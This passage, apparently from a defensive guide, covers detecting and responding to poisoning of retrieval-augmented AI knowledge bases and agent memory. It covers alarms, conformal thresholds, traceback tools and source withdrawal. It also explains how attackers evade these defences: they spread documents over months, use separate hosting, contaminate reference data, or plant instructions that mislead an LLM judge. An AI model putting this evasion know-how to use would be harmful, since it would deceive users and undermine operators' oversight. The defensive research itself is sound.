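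- A cluster alarm goes off if the day's new documents are unusually similar. Lee and Kim's similarity threshold of 0.95 caught 85.8% of reworded campaigns and flagged 1.8% of honest pairs, which gives a factor of about 48.
- A hosting alarm goes off if several of the new documents come from the same server. Suppose this happens with 60% of campaigns and on 3% of ordinary topic-days, a factor of 20.

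| Alarms so far | Probability of a campaign, independent arrivals | Probability of a campaign, clumpy arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |
| Burst | 0.18% | 0.004% |
| Burst and cluster | 8% | 0.18% |
| Burst, cluster and hosting | 63% | 3.5% |

The last column uses the clumpy arrivals from the earlier example, in which eight or more honest documents arrive on 3.9% of days. This lowers the burst factor from 540 to about 11 and the final probability from 63% to 3.5%. The defender sees the same three alarms in both cases, so knowing how irregularly honest documents arrive matters as much as having the alarms.

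The cluster factor is only an illustration, because Lee and Kim's 1.8% is a share of passage pairs, whereas the factor should be the share of ordinary topic-days on which the new documents form a cluster. The defender must also limit the test to new documents. If a scan covered all 200 documents on each topic and wrongly flagged 1.8% of them, it would flag three or four per topic on average, and many topics would have a cluster alarm every day even without a poisoning campaign.

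The starting odds are a guess too, since nobody knows how often attackers target a typical knowledge base. If attackers run one campaign a year instead of one a month, the 63% falls to 12%.

If the signals are independent, requiring all three alarms catches only 31% of campaigns, while the burst alarm alone catches 59%. A defender can instead add up the evidence, so that a strong signal makes up for a missing one. In this example, though, the probability of a campaign is only 0.13% when the cluster and hosting alarms go off without a burst, so the defender would need stronger versions of those signals or a fourth signal.

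### One event, several alarms

Multiplying the factors is correct only if the alarms are independent, both on days with a campaign and on days without. Alarms caused by honest activity often aren't. When a company recalls a car, dozens of newspapers publish the same agency report within hours. The recall causes a burst, the shared text causes a cluster, and newspapers with the same owner may share a server. A single event can therefore set off three alarms, and multiplying their factors counts it three times.

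The factor for a second alarm should be calculated only from days on which the first alarm also went off. If 30% of honest bursts contain a cluster, because many bursts come from news, the cluster factor is 85.8/30, or about 3, instead of 48. If documents share a server in 20% of honest bursts with clusters, the hosting factor falls from 20 to 3. With these invented but plausible figures, the probability of poisoning after three alarms is 1.5% instead of 63%, or 0.03% if arrivals are clumpy.

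A defender can use past alarms to estimate how often honest bursts also contain clusters or share servers. In the example, the daily burst test produces about 4,000 false alarms a year even with independent arrivals, and reviewing a random 200 of them would give a rough estimate. The review would also show which honest causes are common enough to justify a separate rule.

### Thresholds from honest data

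All these calculations need an estimate of how often a campaign sets off each alarm, and few operators have real campaigns to measure. Conformal methods avoid this by setting a threshold from honest examples alone. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, explain the standard version. The defender collects n honest items that played no part in building the detector, and gives each a score, with higher scores for more suspicious items. A new item then gets a conformal p-value:

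p = (1 + number of honest scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

If 24 of 500 honest items score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 25/501, or just under 5%. A defender who flags everything with a p-value of 5% or less will flag an honest item at most 5% of the time. This limit on false alarms holds for any scoring method, including a useless one, so it doesn't guarantee that the method will catch poison.

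Li and colleagues used 500 honest questions to set the threshold for CoordGuard, which scores how closely the documents retrieved for a question resemble one another.

| Chosen limit on false alarms | Honest questions on which CoordGuard intervened |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 9.6% |
| 20% | 20.6% |
| 30% | 30.8% |

Three of the four rates are slightly above the limit, which doesn't contradict the theory. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) explain in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the guarantee limits the average rate over all the sets of honest examples a defender might have collected. A defender with an unlucky set can exceed the limit for as long as they use that set. Bates and colleagues also give a stricter version that holds for a chosen share of sets, such as 90%, but it sometimes catches fewer real outliers.

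The number of honest examples, each covering one topic for one day, limits how strict the threshold can be. With 500 examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.2%. Testing 10,000 topics a day at that threshold would give about 20 false alarms. Reducing that to one a day requires at least 9,999 honest examples.

A defender may care more about the share of alarms that are false than about the share of honest items flagged. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe this share as the proportion of investigation effort that is wasted. The usual way to limit it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most:

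k × chosen limit / m

It then flags the first k items. With 10,000 topics and a limit of 20%, a topic that stands out alone needs a p-value of 0.002% or less, which requires at least 49,999 honest topic-days for comparison. Five days of records on every topic would supply that many, but five days in the same week share the same news.

This limit is also an average, as *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out, so the share of false alarms in any one batch can be much higher. This matters a great deal when campaigns are rare, because every alarm on a day with no campaign is false. A 20% limit means only that such a day has at most a 20% chance of any alarm. In a month with one campaign, the other 29 days could include about six with false alarms. Most of the days with alarms would then have only false ones, even though the procedure was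 working as designed.

### When the guarantee lapses

The guarantee requires honest examples and new honest items to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Documents that arrive over time are often not exchangeable. A threshold set in a quiet spring will produce too many false alarms during an autumn election, when honest pages on the same subject arrive faster and resemble one another more. Li and colleagues recommend recalculating the threshold after any change to the documents, the search method, the embedding model or the number of documents retrieved.

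The problem shows up in the p-values of honest items. If the guarantee holds, about 5% of them should be below 5%, about 10% below 10%, and so on. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) made this check on particle collisions. The p-values were visibly uneven when the reference set was ordinary collisions from a neighbouring energy range. When the reference collisions came from the same range as the tested ones, 4.5% of the p-values fell below 5%, close to the expected share. An operator can make the same comparison each month on a random sample of new documents that a person has checked.

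Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, found that undetected poison among the "honest" examples usually makes a detector miss more attacks without causing more false alarms. Old poison tends to have high scores, so new poison looks less unusual beside it. In the example, suppose the defender has 9,999 reference topic-days and flags p-values of 0.01% or less. If one of those topic-days contains an unnoticed campaign, a new campaign with a slightly lower score gets a p-value of 0.02% at best, and the defender misses it.

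Deleting the most suspicious examples from the reference set without checking them raises the false positive rate above the limit, because some are legitimate and removing them sets the threshold too low. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person check a limited number of the highest-scoring examples, such as 50, and remove only the confirmed outliers. In their experiments, this caught more outliers without exceeding the limit. They also identify an exception for adversarial data. An attacker who fills the reference set with unusually low-scoring documents can lower the threshold and overwhelm reviewers with false alarms.

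Combining conformal p-values can also cause too many false alarms. Suppose an operator wants to know whether any of a day's documents are poisoned. A common method, Fisher's test, adds up −2 ln p for every document and raises an alarm if the total is too high for independent p-values. But conformal p-values aren't independent, because they all depend on the same honest examples. If those examples happen to have low scores, all the new documents look more suspicious. Bates and colleagues calculate that if the operator tests three times as many documents as there are examples, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time. With even more documents, the rate approaches 50%. Raising the test's threshold corrects this, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps its average guarantee without any change.

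### Reviewers' time and the cost of each error

A false alarm limit is easier to judge as a workload than as a percentage. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a detector that tests data every ten seconds with a false alarm limit of 0.1%, which allows about one false alarm every three hours.

Suppose one reviewer can check 18 alarms a day, at 20 minutes each. The daily burst test produces 11 false alarms a day if honest documents arrive independently, which the reviewer can handle with time to spare. If the documents arrive in clumps, it produces 390, which would take 130 hours to check. The defender then has to raise the threshold, hire more people or send the reviewer only the bursts that another signal supports. Ranking bursts by estimated probability is useful even if the probabilities are wrong, as long as the bursts more likely to be campaigns come first.

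The cost of each mistake gives another way to set the threshold. If a review costs $20 and an undetected campaign does $10,000 of damage, reviewing is worthwhile when the probability of a campaign is above 20/10,000, or 0.2%. Removing documents without a review needs stronger evidence, because it harms honest sources and their readers. If F is the cost of wrongly removing honest documents and M the cost of leaving a campaign in place, removal makes sense when:

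probability of a campaign > F / (F + M)

If F is $2,000 and M is $10,000, the threshold for removal is 17%. The three alarms in the example would justify removal under the naive estimate of 63%, but only a review under the 1.5% estimate that allows for news events.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in network security, where acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and analyses policies that wait before responding. For a knowledge base, waiting for a second signal would save reviewers' time, but the system might keep using poisoned documents in the meantime.

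### Who bears the false alarms

An overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 30% of documents on specialist topics, which make up 2% of the total, and 0.4% of all other documents. The overall rate is about 1%. Conformal thresholds have the same weakness because their standard guarantee applies to honest items on average, not to each kind of source.

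False alarms do concentrate on particular kinds of honest document. In tests reported in *Utility Under Attack*, two detectors that look for hidden instructions flagged about 4% of ordinary text but 42.8% of harmless sentences containing words common in attacks. People who write about computer security would get most of those false alarms. These detectors examine content, but detectors based on timing, similarity and sources also misjudge particular kinds of honest document. Jin et al. and Li et al. report results by dataset, not by type of source, so we don't know how large the problem is for the following groups.

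If local newspapers share an owner and run the same agency reports, counting them as one source for a story is reasonable, but blocking their sites could remove the only local reporting in the knowledge base.

Grassroots groups deliberately coordinate. Residents opposing a new road may post versions of one template letter on the same evening, from new accounts or from free websites with the same host. A professional lobbying firm can pay for separate hosting, different wording and older accounts, so these signals can be more likely to flag volunteers than a well-funded campaign.

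In a specialist field, a handful of people may write nearly everything. Researchers on a rare disease use the same terms, cite one another and publish around the same annual conference, which can look like coordination. Their documents are also the hardest to replace, and most of the damage from CoordGuard's filtering was to answers that relied on a single source.

On SciFact, CleanBase wrongly flagged only about 0.1% of the 5,183 honest documents, or roughly five, but even so few errors can matter to people who need those documents. In the test with questions written from wrongly flagged documents, the system retrieved the source for every SciFact question before cleaning and for 78.3% of them afterwards. That percentage fits 18 out of 23 questions, so CleanBase had probably removed the documents that answered the other five, though the sample is very small.

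Emergency notices probably combine more of the signals than any other honest documents. If a laboratory finds bacteria in a region's water, 15 councils may post the same warning within an hour, all linking to one agency. Delaying these notices also does the most harm, because people need the warning that day. An operator can register official channels in advance and review alarms about their documents first, though an attacker who takes over one of those channels would also get the faster review.

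Setting a separate threshold for each group would spread false alarms more evenly. It requires enough honest examples from every group, and small groups have the fewest. A looser threshold for one group also gives attackers a reason to imitate that group.

### When a lower ranking becomes exclusion

Ranking suspicious sources lower, unlike removing them, keeps their documents in the collection, but it can still do harm. *Utility Under Attack*, published in August 2026, measured this harm in a memory system for AI agents, which stores past conversations and searches them before answering, much as RAG searches a knowledge base. The test used 120 questions, each with its answer somewhere in about 250 exchanges of conversation, and the system retrieved 15 memories per question.

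The researcher added three false memories per question, writing them in plain language without optimising them. The false memories made up 1.2% of the collection. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%, and a filter that examined the content of new memories rejected none of the 360 false ones.

The system's other defence used the channel each memory came through. Its ranking score included:

score = wₛ × similarity to the question + wₜ × trust

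Trust was 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted channels, such as web pages. With the original weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, a false memory could outrank a trusted one if its similarity was higher by more than 0.175 (0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60). The false memories' similarity was higher by 0.32 on average because they repeated the wording of the question. The defence therefore did almost nothing, and accuracy was 31.7%.

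Changing the weights to 0.45 and 0.35 raised the required advantage to 0.544, and accuracy recovered to 47.5%. But in that test, only the false memories were labeled untrusted. In a fairer test, most of the untrusted memories were harmless, and accuracy rose from 31.7% to 70.0%. Even this overstates the benefit, because none of the harmless untrusted memories contained an answer, so ranking them lower only removed distractions.

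The last test had no attack. The memories containing the answers were genuine but had arrived through an untrusted channel. Adding the trust term reduced accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2%, and the system then retrieved no memory containing an answer for any of the 120 questions.

The formula explains why the loss was total. An untrusted memory that matched the question perfectly would score 0.45. A trusted memory with a similarity of only 0.46 would score 0.45 × 0.46 + 0.35 × 0.7, or 0.452, and rank above it. A long conversation on related subjects easily contains 15 such trusted memories, so the lower ranking effectively excluded untrusted memories even though they were still stored. The system said it didn't know in 96.2% of its answers, which is safer than giving a false answer but no more useful to somebody who needs the right one. A study that measured only attack success would have missed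 this loss because there was no attack.

Few real systems would get all their evidence from untrusted channels. The paper estimates that if 10% of the evidence came from such channels, the system would lose about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. A knowledge base built from the open web could be much closer to the extreme case, because the operator doesn't control the sources of nearly everything in it.

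The paper also concludes that no weight would work, since any weight strong enough to stop the false memories would also exclude genuine ones, but it tested only two weights with one embedding model. A weight just strong enough to overcome the false memories' 0.32 advantage might let some genuine evidence through, particularly where few trusted memories are relevant. But an attacker could optimise the false memories to gain a larger advantage, which would force the operator to use a stronger weight. The paper proposes limiting how many of the retrieved memories can be untrusted, so that some can still appear without taking over the results, but it didn't build or test such a limit.

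## What to do with flagged documents

From mildest to harshest, an operator can label flagged documents, limit how many places one group of them may take in the retrieved set, rank them lower, hold them for review, remove them, or withdraw everything their source has supplied. The harsher responses generally stop more poison but do more damage when a flag is wrong.

### Matching the response to the evidence

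The cost-based rule for removal can be extended to milder responses, which cost less when the alarm is false but prevent only part of the damage. If F is the cost of a false alarm, M the damage from a campaign and e the share of that damage the response prevents, the response is worthwhile when:

probability of a campaign > F / (F + e × M)

The table uses $10,000 for M, as before. The other figures are invented to show how the rule works.

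| Response | What a false alarm does | Cost of a false alarm | Damage prevented | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Makes readers doubt a sound page | $10 | 10% | 1% |
| Limit places | Keeps some honest passages from the model | $50 | 20% | 2.4% |
| Rank lower | Makes pages appear less often, perhaps never | $500 | 50% | 9% |
| Hold for review | Hides pages until somebody checks them | $200 | 100% | 2% |
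| Remove | Deletes pages until somebody notices the mistake | $2,000 | 100% | 17% |
| Withdraw the source | Deletes everything the source supplied | $20,000 | 100% | 67% |

Holding a flagged document for review requires less evidence than ranking it lower, although it looks harsher. A hold keeps any poison out of the knowledge base and ends when a reviewer makes a decision, while a lower ranking can last for years without anybody noticing. This advantage disappears if the review queue is months long, because a hold then has almost the same effect as removal.

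Limiting how many retrieved documents can come from one suspicious group does little against a real campaign. Li and colleagues tried keeping only the most central document from the group and replacing the rest with lower-ranked documents. The attack still succeeded 45% to 49% of the time, compared with 57.6% without a defence and 16.7% when they removed the whole group. One poisoned document is often enough, and the replacements sometimes included more poison. A limit is better suited to groups that are probably honest, such as newspapers with one owner.

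An operator can reduce the harm from wrongly removing documents by replacing them with the next most relevant ones. Li and colleagues tested this on honest questions for which CoordGuard had removed a group of honest documents. The model answered 21.9% of these questions correctly with no filtering, 14.5% after the removal, and 27.9% with the replacements. This is a best case because the replacements contained no poison. Replacement also depends on other documents having the answer.

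### Holding new documents under a deadline

An operator can hide every new document until it passes a check, but this delays honest documents too. Bounded Provisional Visibility, the method by Xu and colleagues, lets the system use a new document immediately but sets a deadline for checking it. Each document is in one of these states:

- **Provisional:** the system can retrieve the document while the check is pending.
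- **Trusted:** the document has passed the check.
- **Hidden:** the deadline arrived before the check finished, so the system no longer retrieves the document. If it passes later, it becomes trusted.
- **Revoked:** a later alarm led the operator to withdraw a trusted document.

A document that fails its check also disappears from the results. A document can be provisional only once, so an attacker can't gain more time by delaying the check.

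A timer enforces the deadline separately from the checker. If hiding a document were another job in the checker's queue, a flood of new documents would delay the hiding too. In a test with the checker 50 times slower than the deadline allowed, unchecked documents stayed visible for about one deadline with the separate timer and about 50 deadlines without it. The method guarantees that:

time visible without a check ≤ deadline + time needed to hide the document

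The second term depends on the database. With one way of updating the search index, it was about 0.43 seconds or less for 95% of documents, which matters if the deadline is one second but not if it is one hour.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 600 newsgroup posts with a one-second deadline and a checker that had fallen several seconds behind. Across five runs, the median number of poisoned retrievals was 49 with no checking, 34 with checking but no deadline, and 7 with the deadline. Checking every document before showing it reduced the number to zero, but clean documents then took 6.3 seconds to appear, compared with 3 milliseconds under provisional admission.

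Provisional admission performed worse than the 3-millisecond figure suggests. All six clean documents in each run reached the deadline before the checker got to them, so the system hid them. Five returned after a median gap of 5.3 seconds, and the sixth had not returned when the test ended. Adding the one second of visibility before the gap gives 6.3 seconds, so clean documents became permanently available no sooner than if the system had checked them first. With the checker this far behind, the method gained one second of early access but allowed seven poisoned retrievals.

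The method is more useful when the checker usually keeps up and the deadline only covers occasional delays. It also suits material that people need immediately, such as emergency notices. For product manuals, a delay of a few hours does little harm, so checking first is safer. If people do the checking and the queue is a day long, a one-hour deadline would make an honest page appear for an hour and then disappear for the next 23.

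The guarantee doesn't cover poisoned documents that the checker wrongly passes. When Xu and colleagues made the checker pass one, two or three poisoned documents, the median number of poisoned retrievals rose from 7 to 9, 13 and 15. They also tried a real detector that examined mainly the text. It caught 125 of 128 documents from the kind of attack it was tuned for, but only 4 of 64 when the attacker added natural-sounding text. It also refused 65 of 320 clean documents. In a longer replay of its decisions, all 38 poisoned documents it passed were still visible at the end.

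Hiding documents can also leave the model with too few results. Hidden documents remain in the search index, so if six of the top ten results are hidden, only four are left. In a test where 30% of documents were hidden, concentrated in certain subjects, fetching twice as many candidates as needed still left 8% of searches short, but fetching four times as many solved the problem.

### Tracing a bad answer

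Some poisoned documents get past every check, and the operator learns of them when a user reports a wrong answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a tool called RAGForensics that searches for the documents responsible:

1. Retrieve the top five documents for the reported question.
2. For each one, ask a language model whether the text tries to produce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is correct.
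3. Set aside the documents that do, and retrieve again.
4. Stop after finding five documents that don't.

RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones in tests of three attacks on three datasets. Even the 2.7% rate produces few false positives because the tool examines only about ten documents, not the whole knowledge base.

RAGForensics is vulnerable because it relies on a language model's judgement, and a poisoned document can contain instructions that mislead that model. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested it against Phantom, an attack that uses such instructions to make the system refuse to answer. RAGForensics missed 79% of the poisoned documents on NQ and 87% on HotpotQA. After the researchers removed the poisoned documents it had found on NQ, the attack still succeeded 90% of the time.

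Their own tool, RAGOrigin, measures each document's influence instead of asking for a verdict. It gives the model the top five documents, then the next five, and continues until the model fails to produce the wrong answer for at least half of these groups. If the model gives the wrong answer with the first group but not the second, the tool examines those ten documents. It scores each one on three measures: how similar its embedding is to the question's, how well a small language model can predict the question from the document, and how well that model can predict the wrong answer from it. The tool puts the measures on a common scale, averages them, divides the documents into two clusters, and treats the cluster with the higher average as the suspected poison.

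Across nine attacks and five datasets, RAGOrigin missed at most about 1% of poisoned documents and wrongly flagged no more than 3% of clean ones. Analyzing each incident took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees. But because RAGOrigin divides documents into two clusters, it always produces a suspect cluster, even if nobody has poisoned anything. The operator therefore has to establish first that the documents caused the error.

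To check whether flagged documents caused a wrong answer, the operator can ask the model the same question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from its training. RAGOrigin collected ordinary model errors, and this test correctly identified 97% of them. With RAGForensics, the operator can remove the suspected documents and ask again, and an unchanged answer suggests that they weren't the cause. Neither test can distinguish a planted document from one that contains an honest mistake.

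An attacker can also misuse these tools by reporting a correct answer as wrong. The tools would then find the documents that support that answer, and an operator who deleted them automatically would be removing honest sources. Zhang and colleagues recommend having a person verify the results.

### Withdrawing what a source supplied

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin find suspicious passages but not who supplied them. *RAGtrap* (Kapelinski and Kreutz) describes a tool that stores a signed record for each passage at ingestion, including its source and a hash of its text. The records are indexed by both hash and source, so an investigator can look up who supplied a suspicious passage, then withdraw everything else from that source.

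Kapelinski and Kreutz ran all three tools on the same 500 poisoned and 500 honest passages:

| Tool | Poisoned passages | Honest passages wrongly flagged | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | 96% found | 13% | 1.7 seconds |
| RAGOrigin | Nearly 100% found | 1% | 0.06 seconds |
| RAGtrap | 99% traced to their source | Doesn't judge passages | 0.00008 seconds |

RAGForensics did worse in this test than in its own paper, probably because the test used a much smaller language model. RAGtrap's speed matters little, since even the slowest tool could examine ten passages in 17 seconds. Its advantage is that it identifies the supplier, but it relies on someone else to decide which passages are suspicious.

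The lookup fails if the text has changed at all. RAGtrap traced 69% of the poisoned passages when the researchers altered a random 30% of them, and 50% when they altered half. An operator can avoid this problem by logging the identifier of every retrieved passage instead of matching text copied from an answer. RAGtrap also gives no result if two sources supplied identical text, which happened with five of the 500 poisoned passages.

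Source records can prevent a lot of unnecessary deletion. Kapelinski and Kreutz created 206 documents that each mixed honest passages with three from an attacker, as a wiki page can have several contributors. Deleting every affected document removed 1,290 passages, of which 672, or 52%, were honest. Withdrawing only the attacker's passages removed 618 and no honest ones.

That perfect result depends on the attacker having a separate identity, which the researchers assigned using the known labels. If an attacker breaks into a newspaper's account, the honest and poisoned articles have the same source. In a test by Xu and colleagues, every way of withdrawing documents removed all the poison. The collateral loss of honest documents was about 83% when they withdrew the whole source, 43% when they withdrew the ingestion batch and zero when they withdrew only the affected items. They recommend the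 narrowest withdrawal that the evidence supports. Withdrawing individual items is safe only if the operator has identified every poisoned one.

A withdrawn document also has to stay withdrawn after the operator restores the database from a backup. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping a record of each withdrawn document for as long as any copy exists and applying those records whenever the operator restores or rebuilds the database.

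### Six pages about a weedkiller

In the earlier example, a gardening page states that a weedkiller is safe beside fish ponds. A month after the crawler found it, a similarity scan groups it with five newer pages, all on domains registered in August 2026. The system has already retrieved the first page for 31 questions. If the defender estimates a 5% chance of a campaign, then according to the table, holding the six pages is justified but removing them is not, so the system hides them and alerts a reviewer.

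The reviewer starts with the innocent explanations that are quickest to check. The batch numbers show whether the pages came from one import, and the hashes show whether they are copies of one article. Contact details and company records may show that one garden-centre chain openly runs all six sites. The retrieval log shows how many people may have received the claim, and therefore how urgent the review is, but it doesn't help explain the pages.

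Suppose the sites name six different owners but share a server and a telephone number. This is good evidence of hidden coordination, but it doesn't show that the weedkiller harms fish. The reviewer still has to compare the pages with the product's official safety instructions, and should do this first when a false claim could injure somebody.

Software can help the reviewer find the important claim. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a tool that looks for words that strongly influence the model and recur across the retrieved documents. With settings that favoured detection, TRACE found at least part of the attacker's answer about 90% of the time on two datasets and over 70% on a third. But it shouldn't make the decision, because honest documents that agree with each other can also trigger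 it. With more balanced settings, it raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions with no poisoned documents, and on 39% in a small test where at least three honest documents supported the correct answer.

The right decision depends on both the claim and the connection between the sites:

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The sites are openly connected, or unconnected | Release the pages, counting connected sites as one source | Remove the pages but keep the sites |
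| The sites hide a common owner | Limit the group to one place and watch the domains | Remove the pages and withdraw everything from the current owner |

If the claim is false and the sites hide a common owner, the operator can use the August registrations to decide how much to withdraw. The first domain's older pages probably came from a previous owner, so the operator can keep those and withdraw only what arrived after the change of owner. The operator should then ask the 31 questions again. If an answer still repeats the false claim, RAGOrigin can search for poisoned documents that the scan missed.

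### Appeals

The owner of a wrongly flagged source needs a way to challenge the decision. The operator should tell the owner which pages are affected and what kind of evidence led to the flag, such as shared hosting, without revealing the exact thresholds. A different reviewer should then consider the appeal within a fixed time. Attackers can appeal too, so a signed statement of good faith isn't enough. Better evidence would be a registrar's confirmation that the owner had merely let a domain lapse, or a reply from a contact address the operator recorded years earlier.

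Many website owners will never appeal, because they don't know that an AI system stopped using their pages. The operator should therefore review a random sample of removed documents without waiting for complaints, and keep hidden copies so that it can reverse mistakes. A restored document should keep its original first-seen time. Otherwise, restoring six pages together would look like a new burst and could trigger another alarm.

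### Resetting the thresholds

Reviewers' findings can be used to measure how accurate each kind of alarm is, instead of guessing. If six of 200 alarms of one kind were real campaigns, its precision is 3%, which justifies holding the flagged documents but not removing them automatically. If 12 of 20 alarms of another kind were real, its precision is 60%, well above the 17% threshold for removal even allowing for the small sample.

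The defender shouldn't add cleared groups to the honest examples used to set the thresholds without also adding a proportionate share of ordinary documents. Cleared groups reached a reviewer because their scores were unusually high, so overrepresenting them would set the threshold too high and let campaigns through. An attacker could exploit this by publishing coordinated pages that are true and waiting for reviewers to clear them. The defender can avoid this bias by drawing a new random sample of documents and having people check it. Between samples, Li and colleagues recommend monitoring how often the filter intervenes and how large the removed groups are. A sudden change in either could mean that the threshold no longer suits the incoming documents, or that an attack has begun.

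## Attackers who go slowly, use many sources or need only one document

An attacker who knows how these detectors work can spread documents over months, place them on unrelated sites or use only one, instead of adding six in one day from one server. Each choice weakens some signals but makes the attack slower, more expensive or less likely to succeed.

### Six documents over 60 days

The example topic gains two honest documents a day, or about 120 in 60 days. That total typically varies by about 11, the square root of 120, in either direction. Six poisoned documents spread over the 60 days add about half a standard deviation, whereas six on one day add more than four. If a topic gains λ honest documents a day and an attacker spreads m documents over T days, the campaign stands out by this many standard deviations:

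m / √(λT)

An attacker who takes four times as long therefore halves the signal.

Counting documents over a long window still works on topics that get few new documents. The table shows how often a 60-day count detects six extra documents if the defender sets each alarm to go off by chance about 0.1% of the time.

| Honest documents in 60 days | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Campaigns caught |
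|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.06% | 100% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.11% | 35% |
| 12 | 25 | 0.07% | 4% |
| 120 | 156 | 0.09% | 0.5% |

With 10,000 topics like the one in the first row, the defender would get about six false alarms every 60 days. These figures are for documents that arrive independently. If honest documents arrive in clumps, with a variance three times the mean as in the earlier example, the chance of a false alarm on each topic rises from 0.06% to 3%, and the defender would get about 300 false alarms in the same period.

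Going slowly also makes similarity harder to use as a second signal. If all six documents arrive on a day with two honest ones, the defender has 28 pairs to compare, and only 13 involve an honest document. If the six are spread over 60 days, the topic's 126 new documents form 7,875 pairs. At the 1.8% match rate that Lee and Kim measured for honest passages, about 140 would match by chance. But a scan such as CleanBase ignores arrival times, so it can still find the six unless the attacker also changes their text to evade it.

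The main drawback of going slowly is the delay. A false claim about an election is useless to the attacker if half the documents arrive after the vote. For a claim about a weedkiller, a two-month delay may not matter, and the attacker doesn't have to wait for all six documents to arrive. In experiments by Zou and colleagues, one poisoned document among the five retrieved changed 48% of answers.

### Cumulative-sum tests

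A 60-day window works best when the campaign falls neatly inside it, but the defender doesn't know when a campaign began or how long it will last. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test avoids this problem by keeping a running score for each topic. If the topic normally gains λ₀ documents a day and the defender wants to detect a rise to λ₁, the score after a day with x new documents is:

new score = max(0, old score + x × ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀))

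Every document raises the score, and every day lowers it a little. It can't fall below zero, so years with few documents don't hide a later rise. The defender gets an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Suppose a topic normally gains one document every 60 days and the defender looks for a rise to seven. Each document then adds 1.95 to the topic's score, and each day subtracts 0.1. Six poisoned documents at ten-day intervals raise the score to about 6.6, so with a threshold of 6.5, the sixth document triggers the alarm. At that threshold, 10,000 such topics produce about one false alarm every two days.

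The test is much slower on a busier topic. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) gives a standard approximation for the average wait before an alarm. The next table shows its results for the example topic, with the threshold set to allow one false alarm per topic every 10,000 days, or one a day across the knowledge base. These results are rough because the approximation works better for larger daily counts.

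| Poisoned documents a day | Average delay | Poisoned documents by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 days | 12 |
| 1 | 27 days | 27 |
| 0.1 (six in 60 days) | 2.6 years | 97 |

An attacker who needs only six documents would finish long before the alarm in the last row. A different test of the same counts wouldn't help much, because CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms, at least when the defender knows the normal and changed rates (*Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods*, 2015). *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) describes the delay as shorter when the two rates differ more. Lowering the threshold also shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, a trade-off that *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls the central problem in designing such tests.

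The defender can do more by changing what the test counts. Narrowing the topic lowers the normal rate, and so does counting only documents from sites the crawler first visited in the past year. If such sites supply 5% of the example topic's documents, the expected number in 60 days falls from 120 to six, so six poisoned documents would double the count. An attacker can respond by using older sites.

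### Trust built over years

The best-documented example of a patient attack is the one on XZ Utils, a free compression program included in most Linux systems. In late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending the project small, useful changes. In 2022, several accounts with almost no other history complained about slow progress and pressed the program's overworked maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and began publishing releases. In February 2024, Jia Tan published a release with a hidden backdoor that could give its maker control of other people's computers through SSH, the standard tool for remote login.

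Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident and disclosed it on 29 March 2024. While measuring a database's speed, he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. By then, the release had reached test versions of several Linux distributions but few of the stable versions that most servers run.

Jia Tan would have looked trustworthy on checks of account age, past behaviour and signatures, having contributed useful work for more than two years and signed the releases with a valid key. The accounts that pressed the maintainer looked more suspicious, because they appeared around the same time and showed little interest in anything else. The published release files also contained a build script that was missing from the project's public code repository. A defender who imports documents can similarly check each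 copy against the publisher's original.

Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which one editor of Chinese Wikipedia created hundreds of fake articles about Russian history, which went unnoticed for more than a decade until they were discovered in 2022. Xu and colleagues plan for attackers who control an authorised source, so their system doesn't accept a document based on its provenance alone.

This approach defeats almost every check on a source's history, but it takes years, and one discovery can expose everything the source ever supplied. Freund found the backdoor through its effect on the system. A defender can also look for effects, by having the AI system answer a fixed list of important questions every night and report any answer that changes. A changed answer usually reflects real news, but a reviewer can trace it to the document that caused it. This works however long the source has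 behaved well, but only for questions on the list.

### Many sources

Separate sources cost only a little more than separate documents. A new .com domain costs roughly $15 a year and basic hosting about $5 a month, so six sites on six servers cost around $450 a year. Expired domains with some history sell for between a few dollars and many thousands, depending largely on how many other sites link to them.

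In the earlier example, the burst, cluster and hosting alarms together gave a 63% probability of a campaign. If the attacker spends about $30 a month on separate servers and the hosting alarm doesn't go off, the probability is only about 3%.

Writing the documents used to cost more, because somebody had to make each one sound different. The attack in *DenialRAG* needs two language model requests per passage of up to 100 words, which cost less than a cent in total with a small model. Signs that a machine wrote a document are also becoming less useful as evidence of poisoning. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 5% of English Wikipedia articles contain AI-generated text.

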